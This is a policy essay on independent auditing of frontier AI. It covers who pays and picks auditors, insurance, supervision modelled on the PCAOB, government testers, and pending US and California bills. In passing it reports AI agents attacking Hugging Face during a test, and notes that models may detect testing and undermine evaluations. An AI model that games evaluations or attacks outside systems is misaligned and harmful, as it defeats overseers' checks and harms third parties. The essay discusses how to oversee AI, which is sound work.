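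Evidence on how rotation affects audit quality comes mainly from Italy, which has required rotation since the 1970s. Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and colleagues found that new auditors there worked longer hours for lower fees, and that accounts seemed less reliable in the first three years after a change of auditor than later. In Gujarat, false reports were common despite the three-year limit. Rotation gives an auditor less to lose by displeasing a client, but an auditor known for leniency can still expect to win the next client.

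### What the AI rules leave to the developer

To keep auditors independent, Illinois's SB 315 rules out financial interests and fees that depend on the result. Andersen's contract with Enron would probably have met both conditions. A developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year, and the Act doesn't clearly stop the auditor from selling the developer other services. If an auditor charged $3 million for the audit and $10 million for security testing, a court might have to decide whether the second contract was a "financial interest".

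The July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act uses the same wording for compliance audits. It also requires the auditor to disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit. The bill requires the Commerce Department to write rules on conflicts and funding for the IVOs that would assess the largest developers. But each developer would still hire its own IVO, and the bill doesn't itself ban fees that depend on the IVO's findings.

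The bill does give IVOs a reason not to be lenient. Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if catastrophic risks from a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless the IVO had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. That is a serious threat to an IVO with no other business. But such failures may take years to appear, while the developer can end the contract much sooner.

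The White House Accord leaves the choice to the companies too.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes fields, or a levy on the whole industry. They see too little evidence to recommend any of these yet, but consider payment by insurers or regulators especially worth exploring.

Business customers seem least suited to choosing and paying the auditor. A hospital cares whether a model gives correct medical advice, but has little reason to pay for an audit of unreleased models that it will never use. A levy on developers' revenue could fund those audits. If six developers had combined revenue of $60 billion, a levy of 0.05% would raise $30 million, enough for six audits at $5 million each. An independent body would need to spend the money, because an industry association would put the developers, as a group,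 back in charge of their own audits.

Assessors need developers' cooperation to see future models, so even a nonprofit that takes no fee has a reason to soften its criticism. Any new payment system would therefore need to come with a legal right of access.

### Random assignment with few auditors

The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms for 473 plants in its first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes that assess frontier AI probably had only a few hundred full-time staff between them in January 2026. METR had between 21 and 50, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20.

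A lottery can still work in such a small field. With six developers and four auditors, a strict auditor would get as much work on average as a lenient one. The lottery would stop working if each developer could strike one auditor without giving a reason, because all six could strike the strictest auditor, which would then get no work. Developers will have some fair objections, for example to an auditor whose staff are about to join a rival. The regulator should accept an objection only if the developer gives a reason the regulator can check.

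Most AI assessors also specialise, so a lottery might send experts on deception to examine a biological safeguard. The regulator could draw only the lead auditor at random and let that auditor hire specialists. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they first have to learn how the client works. At the current pace of releases, a three-year term would cover roughly ten models from the same developer.

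Repeat checks would be harder to arrange. The Gujarat colleges that did them never audited the plants in the experiment, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked. With only four auditors, one might go easy on another that could be checking its work the next year. Government testers would be a better choice to do the repeat checks.

The accuracy bonus would suit only part of an AI audit. A second team can recount how many dangerous requests a filter blocked, but it can't measure the true chance of a catastrophe. Paying auditors to match a second team's estimate of that chance would encourage them to give the conventional answer, as Prat's reputation-minded experts do.

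### Letting an insurer choose

AI Frontiers' essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers select and pay IVOs is a key flaw in the FRONTIER Act and similar schemes. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers stand to lose their own money if the assessment is wrong.

Suppose an insurer agrees to pay up to $1 billion if a developer's model causes a disaster. A strict auditor correctly puts the chance of a full payout at 3% a year, and a lenient one puts it at 1%. If the insurer relies on the lenient auditor, it will charge about $10 million a year, plus its own costs, but pay out an average of $30 million a year. So the insurer has a reason to hire the strict auditor, while a developer paying for its own audit might prefer the lenient one. The developer can then lower its premium by making the model safer.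 The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares this with car insurance, where insurers offer discounts for safe driving and compulsory cover provides money for victims.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) makes a fuller case for insurance. Trout argues that developers have too little reason to be careful because they are racing each other, their rivals share the benefits of their safety research, and a company that caused a catastrophe could go bankrupt before paying for it. Insurers have improved safety in other industries, for example by paying for crash ratings for cars and inspecting nuclear power plants. Trout works for a company that helps insurers price AI risk, but finished the research before joining it.

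Trout accepts the usual worry that companies take more risks when they are insured, but thinks insurance can still reduce harm where companies were already taking too many risks without it.

### Losses too large to insure

The strongest objection is that a catastrophe could cost far more than any policy pays. If the policy covers $1 billion and the disaster would cost $100 billion, a repair that lowers the disaster's yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points saves the insurer $1 million a year on average and saves society $100 million. The insurer wouldn't spend $5 million a year on that repair, even though society would save far more than that. Trout cites estimates that the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost $10 billion and that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover for much smaller harms.

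Catastrophe bonds could provide more money. Investors would put up cash in advance, collect regular payments from the developer, and lose some or all of the cash if a defined disaster happened. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover for a developer's licence. But if the developer issuing the bond also chose the expert who estimated the risk for investors, it would have the same influence over that estimate as a company has over a credit rating it pays for.

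Trout prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its policyholders own. The developers would insure each other, and none would control the board. They would have good reason to watch each other, because one company's disaster could turn the public against all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident turned people against nuclear power. However, in an industry this small, the companies under audit would together own the organisation that hired the auditors.

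A law requiring insurance would also have to stop developers from insuring themselves. Google and Microsoft already own subsidiaries that insure their parent companies. If a policy from such a subsidiary counted, the developer would again be choosing and paying its own auditor.

### What insurers don't know

Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and few such records exist for AI. They also can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers lacked good ways to verify customers' security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG and other insurers have already asked regulators to let them limit their liability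 for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

Trout answers that every new risk starts without records. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers with very little data estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of running a reactor, which was much closer to the actual rate than a government report's estimate of one in 20,000. Testers can also attack a working AI system fairly cheaply to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a reactor. Trout concedes that rapid change in AI is a difficulty, since last year's losses may be little help in predicting losses from next year's models. Insurance would therefore still require frequent audits with good access to the developer, but the insurer would order them.

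A liability insurer's interests also differ from the public's because it pays for harm only when its customer is legally responsible. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers have stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An insurer could put similar pressure on an AI auditor. Trout suggests making developers liable for certain catastrophes whether or not they were negligent, which would reduce the incentive to hide evidence of negligence. Whoever pays the auditor, the law should require the full report to go directly from the auditor to the regulator, so that the insurer can't keep it secret.

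## Who supervises the auditors, and whether government should do the testing

Someone has to notice when an audit is poor, no matter who hires and pays the auditor. A careless audit can produce the same favourable report as a careful one, and outsiders may not learn which they relied on until something goes wrong. Some bills now in Congress would have a government office supervise private AI auditors, and another would have government staff test the models directly.

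### How accountants lost the right to supervise themselves

Until 2002, American accountants mostly supervised each other. Their professional institute wrote the auditing standards, and every three years each large firm hired another firm to review its work. The Public Oversight Board oversaw these reviews, but it couldn't punish anyone and depended on the profession for funding. In 2000 it planned special reviews of whether auditors held shares in their clients, and the profession refused to pay for them. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and gave it a clean report, which came out about a month after Enron went bankrupt. The board voted to dissolve itself in January 2002.

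The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the job of supervising auditors to the PCAOB, which keeps part of each of its inspection reports secret. Legally it is a nonprofit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its five members, can remove them, and approves its rules and budget. Exactly two of the five must be accountants.

The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random, then read the files and question the people who did the work. In 2024 they found that the four largest firms lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 20% of the audits reviewed, down from 26% a year earlier. The board can fine a firm, ban individuals or cancel a firm's registration, which ends its work for listed companies. The board's largest fine so far,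 $25 million, went to KPMG's Dutch firm in 2024 for widespread cheating on training exams.

A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for all this, so the auditors can no longer cut off their supervisor's funding, as they once did. The levy supported a budget of about $400 million in 2025. Politicians can still cut off the money. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its work to the SEC, and the plan failed only because the Senate's rules kept it out of a budget bill. The SEC has since replaced the board's chair and most of its members.

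### Whether inspection improves audits

Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett studied how investors reacted to the inspections in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020). If a company announces better profits than expected, its share price should rise more when investors trust the figures. Inspections began to affect companies at different times, depending on who audited them and when their financial year ended, so the researchers could compare companies already under the new system with similar ones not yet under it.

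Share prices responded more strongly to unexpected profits after public oversight began, and trading around annual reports increased. Oversight began on staggered dates, which makes it less likely that some other part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act caused these changes. But the study measures investors' trust, and investors could be wrong to trust an inspected audit.

Phillip Lamoreaux studied the audits themselves in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016). Many foreign companies list their shares in the United States, but some governments, including China's and for some years France's, refused to let the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, inspect auditors in their countries. Lamoreaux could therefore compare foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not, all working under the same American rules.

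The study found no difference in quality between the groups before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Part of the improvement may have come from expecting an inspection, since the study compares auditors the board *could* inspect with those it couldn't.

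Supervision also drives some auditors out of the market. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Act, and that these firms tended to do worse work than those that stayed. Enough firms remained to audit listed companies, but frontier AI has so few qualified assessors that losing two or three could leave a developer with nobody suitable to hire.

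### KPMG and the secret inspection lists

KPMG's inspection results were worse than its main rivals', and in 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, an inspector from the board. Sweet brought confidential documents and told his new colleagues which KPMG audits the board planned to examine. Jeffrey Wada, an inspector who still worked at the board and wanted a job at KPMG, leaked later lists. KPMG staff went back over the files for some of the listed audits before the inspectors reached them.

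A KPMG partner heard about the 2017 list and reported it, and the firm told the authorities. KPMG dismissed five partners, and in 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million to settle this case and a separate one over exam cheating.

The leak could have made the inspections unreliable as a measure of audit quality. Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits, 30% of them badly, and inspectors review 50. If the firm knows which 50 and fixes most of the bad ones beforehand, the inspectors might find faults in only 5% of them, while about 30% of the other 950 are still bad.

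Staff at an AI supervisor would face the same temptation in a much smaller labour market. Anyone who knew which safeguards the government planned to retest next month would be valuable to an auditor or a developer. The supervisor could choose what to retest at the last minute, or ban staff from moving straight to a firm they had inspected. But a ban would make the jobs harder to fill, because few people with these skills would rule out their most likely next employer.

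### The case for private verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a system in which private companies do much of the regulating. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. The government would set a target, such as a maximum rate for some kind of failure, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators could compete by finding better or cheaper methods, and the government would remove any that let their clients miss the target.

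The advantage of private regulators is that officials would only need to know whether a method works. One regulator might attack a model with thousands of automated requests and another might study its internal calculations, without waiting for a government department to rewrite its rules. Private regulators could also offer salaries closer to what developers pay.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on the White House's AI plan, suggested a voluntary alternative to Hadfield's compulsory scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer that joined would get some protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. That protection might attract companies that would fight compulsion, but if the verifier were lax, people hurt by a model would have lost part of their right to sue and gained little safety.

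Fathom relies on competition between licensed verifiers too. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants them to answer for what happens in the real world.

Competition could also lower standards, because developers choose their verifiers and might prefer an easy one. Clark and Hadfield would have the government supervise the verifiers. The scheme therefore needs a capable public supervisor, even though its main selling point is that government lacks the skills to do the verifiers' work itself. Government could still fill this role, since checking a test usually takes fewer people than running it, but it would need enough skill to recognise a bad test.

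### How the FRONTIER Act would license and remove verifiers

The July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act would have a new under secretary of commerce for AI security supervise the auditors. This official would license the IVOs that assess the largest developers.

An applicant would submit a plan that sets out its tests and measures, how it would prescribe repairs and check that the developer made them, how it would keep its methods up to date, and who would do the work. Panels of experts on particular dangers could advise the under secretary. Before granting a licence, the under secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

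The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan proved materially misleading, if it departed from the plan badly enough to impair its work, if it lost its independence, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. Accounting firms face nothing quite like the rule on obsolete methods. The rule suits AI because a test that worked on one model may be useless on the next if that model can detect testing.

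The bill is weaker on what happens between granting a licence and taking it away:

| | PCAOB | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular inspection of the auditor's work | Yes, every one to three years | Not required, though officials can demand the files and order a second assessment to check the findings |
| Fines for poor work | Yes | None in the licensing section |
| Removal from the market | Yes | Yes |
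| Money for supervision | Levy on listed companies and brokers | No dedicated source |

Commerce could fill some of these gaps by regulation, since the bill tells it to write rules on when an IVO must take corrective action. Otherwise its main penalty would be revoking an IVO's license, which it might hesitate to do. In 2005, US prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG for selling illegal tax shelters. They settled for $456 million instead of indicting the firm, partly because Andersen's collapse had left only four big auditors. If there were just three licensed IVOs, revoking one's license would cut off its clients and send them all to the other two. A supervisor that could also fine an IVO or restrict it to certain kinds of work would be more likely to act.

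The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. These reports would at least give Congress warning if the market failed to develop.

Brundage and colleagues, who proposed the assurance levels for AI audits, want an "auditor of auditors" to check whether auditors do competent and independent work. This body would be closer to the PCAOB, which inspects finished audits, than to a licensing office. A licence shows that an auditor had a good plan when it applied. Inspections can show whether the auditor followed that plan when a client was pressing to launch on schedule. AI auditing needs both licensing and inspection, but the FRONTIER Act is much clearer about licensing.

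### What California has enacted

California has already created a version of this system. Senate Bill 813 didn't pass in 2025, its first year, but Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026, along with Assembly Bill 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the two tiers these laws set up. From January 1, 2029, anyone in California who audits whether an AI company's controls comply with state law must register with a state agency. An auditor who wants a stronger credential can choose to apply to become an independent verification organization (IVO).

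Registered auditors may not check their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the past 12 months. They must keep their reports and evidence for at least ten years. Applicants register mainly by supplying information, such as their qualifications and procedures, so registration alone is weak evidence of competence.

The larger gap is that neither law requires an AI developer to have an audit. A developer might still want one because it can reduce the company's legal liability. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the Assembly bill, said the state couldn't expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws still allow a developer to rely on its own assessments. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both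 bills because it said they would create a Californian system while national and international standards were still developing, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported.

Nine days later, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing IVOs on site at frontier developers. On November 18 he released recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists Hadfield among the experts who advised on them. The recommendations would need new legislation to become binding. Connecticut has chosen a smaller step, a pilot programme for private verification.

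### Government testers inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act would make government evaluators, rather than private verifiers, the main testers of AI models. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft followed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the evaluators would work inside AI companies, testing models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

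Testing models before internal use has a big advantage over testing them at release, because unreleased models were involved in the incidents of 2026. An evaluator who works on site can also notice things that nobody would put in a report, such as a monitoring team that has lost half its staff.

Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself and that Americans' safety shouldn't depend on a company's promise (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In September, advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies had written to Senate leaders with a similar demand. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they asked for mandatory standards set by "the government, not AI companies", and for compulsory independent audits.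 The letter contains no demand that government employees do the testing, so Fathom could agree with much of it.

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing at the Energy Department, some of it classified. Developers would have had to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

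Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, 2026, combines the two approaches. IVOs would do the testing, but a developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had argued in October that competition makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain because a careful company risks falling behind (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). A duty on every developer would reduce that risk.

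| | Who tests | What a release requires | Who can stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Licensed IVOs | No approval | Commerce secretary, if the catastrophic risk is imminent |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Government approval | The government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Meeting the government's safety standards | Commerce secretary |

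Drug regulation works somewhat like the MONITOR Act. The manufacturer pays for the clinical trials, and the Food and Drug Administration decides whether to approve the drug. But the agency employs thousands of people who can reanalyse the trial data. If a government office approved AI models but had no staff who could question an IVO's results, the IVO would in effect be making the decision.

### Boeing's certifying engineers

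The Boeing 737 MAX is the usual example of the danger of letting private parties do a regulator's work. The plane had software called MCAS that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. If the sensor was faulty, MCAS could force a plane that was flying normally towards the ground. Planes crashed this way off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

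The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised about 1,500 Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed them, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. During development Boeing made the plane's MCAS flight-control software much more powerful, but it didn't tell the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees with delegated authority said they had perceived undue pressure.

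An IVO would be more independent of the developer than these engineers were of Boeing, since its staff would work for a separate firm with a government licence. The White House Accord's internal teams are more like those engineers. But the FAA had also delegated so much, to so many people, that it no longer knew enough to ask the right questions about MCAS, and an AI regulator could easily repeat that failure.

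The FAA couldn't simply take the work back either. Its acting head told senators in 2019 that this would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. In 2020 Congress kept the delegation but gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees could do the work, and banned managers from interfering with them.

So the case counts against a weak regulator at least as much as against private testing. It also doesn't settle who should test AI models, because that dispute often comes from disagreement about who has the expertise, who is easier to capture, who can act quickly, or who may decide how much risk is acceptable.

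### Whether the government has enough experts

Most of the expertise is in the companies. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. This is a problem for private verifiers as well as for government, because both have to recruit from the same people.

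The federal government's main civilian testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has worked through voluntary agreements with developers. Congress had not formally authorised it as of June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft bill described in that article, from which the FRONTIER Act developed, would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre. The PCAOB spends about four times as much on supervising auditors alone.

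The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), however, argues that because there are only roughly five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. It also warns that any requirement to pass a government test will be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release.

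A rough calculation suggests that the government could afford its own evaluators. If it placed 15 in each of five companies, and each cost $500,000 a year with equipment and support, the total would be $37.5 million a year. Hiring 75 good people would be harder than paying for them, because ordinary federal salaries are far below what the developers offer. A nonprofit corporation like the PCAOB, whose chair earned over $600,000 in some years, can pay more. Britain's AI Security Institute is evidence that a government can recruit well if it makes the effort. It has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its budget in 2025 was about £66 million a year.

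The July text of the FRONTIER Act supports the criticism that the bill barely creates the office meant to carry it out. It introduces the under secretary in its definitions, as an official whom the commerce secretary appoints, and requires that official to write three sets of regulations within 180 days. In the section-by-section description from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, no section sets up a staff or provides a budget. Developers would pay fees, but only enough to cover the cost of their registration.

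A developer doesn't have to hire an IVO until a year after the under secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client. Suppose Congress passed the bill on March 1, 2027. If the office finished its rules on time in August and issued the first such licence in January 2028, the first developers would need an IVO by January 2029. If the office had too few people to judge the applications, the requirement might never take effect.

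A supervisor wouldn't have to repeat every test to keep private verifiers honest. Suppose six developers each get two IVO reports a year. If a government team repeated the main tests behind three of those 12 reports each year, chosen at random, each report would have a 25% chance of being retested. Over four years, each developer would have a 90% chance of having at least one report retested. The team would need strong technical skills, but far fewer people than continuous testing at every company would require.

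### Who is easier to capture, and who is faster

A private verifier wants to keep the developer as a client. A government evaluator doesn't depend on the developer's fees, but may hope to work for the company later, or may come to see things as it does after two years of working alongside its staff. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked an outside expert, David Beim, why its examiners had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim found that they had been too deferential to the banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations inspectors at power plants, but it normally reassigns them within seven years. At an AI company, a year or two might be a better limit.

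Politicians can capture a regulator too. Hatheway warns that a federal review run by intelligence officials and influenced by the technology companies would be no better than relying on a few chief executives. A company might also fear that officials would use the tests against it. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Pentagon banned Anthropic in February 2026, and in June the government forced it to suspend its best models. Whatever the merits of those decisions, a developer in a dispute with the administration would have reason to worry about government employees reading its internal files. Private verifiers would give it some protection, provided officials couldn't remove them for conclusions they disliked.

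A private firm can hire someone within a week and change its tests in an afternoon, while government rules take months. Most of the SAFE AI Act wouldn't apply until 18 months after it passed, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem. At the current pace, a developer would release about five major models in that time. But only the government can order a company to stop, and it can do so quickly. In June, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline without needing a new law.

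Laws can also fail to cover the problems they are meant to address. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown, but covers only systems that a company offers to others and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. A regulator with the power to update definitions could fix such a mistake sooner than Congress could.

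### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The two sides partly agree on standards. Clark and Hadfield want the government to set the target, and Fathom wants one public standard. The advocacy groups want government standards but would accept independent evaluators. They disagree mainly over how much the standard should leave for the evaluator to decide.

Under the FRONTIER Act, each IVO proposes its own way to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as having no binding federal safety standards. If one IVO would tolerate a 1% chance of disaster from a very useful model and another would tolerate only 0.1%, unelected organizations are deciding how much danger the public should bear for the sake of a product, which isn't a technical question.

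The SAFE AI Act would keep such decisions with the government. CAISI could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A private verifier would probably not have that kind of authority over its own client. But if an official sets a bad standard, every developer has to follow it, whereas a mistake by one of several competing verifiers affects only that verifier's clients.

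The government could set a limit, such as the largest acceptable share of sessions in which an internal agent runs without monitoring, and let private and public testers find different ways to measure it. This works for things people can count. But estimates of the chance of a catastrophe depend largely on the method, so letting testers choose the method would also give them much of the decision.

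### When developers write the rules

OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act and supported both of California's new laws. Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill. Critics see this as *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it.

A company could gain from this by supporting either demanding rules that its smaller rivals can't afford or weak rules that prevent stronger ones. A September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology warned about the first possibility, "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

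The FRONTIER Act probably does little to protect established companies from competition, because its most expensive duty applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. If an IVO cost $10 million a year, that would be about 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and 0.05% for one with $20 billion a year. A startup below the threshold wouldn't need an IVO. A similar duty without a size threshold would be much more suspicious.

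The charge of weakness is more serious for Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October. Developers could pay their evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that it posed an imminent risk of a catastrophe. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority if there was no strong federal law. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns, and that the bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

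Anthropic replied that the draft reflects proposals the company had already published. It said the draft would let the government block or deter dangerous deployments and would require testing, openness and independent evaluation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier labs had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

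The two texts support Bullock. Both Anthropic's draft and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop other federal agencies from using their own powers against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, so Hashim's complaint on that point also applies to the FRONTIER Act, the stronger bill. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary act first and defend the order at a hearing later, while under Anthropic's draft the model stays in use until a judge agrees. Waiting for a judge could matter a great deal if a model were out of control on a power grid.

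A proposal can be good even if a company wrote or supports it. Developers know which tests are practical, and a law written without them might demand measurements that nobody can make. But a company's involvement gives legislators a reason to check the clauses a developer has most interest in softening, those that cover who picks the tester, who can stop a model, and what happens after a bad result. Miranda Bogen, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta and now works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, says testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Government evaluators would have the same problem if nobody had to act on what they found.
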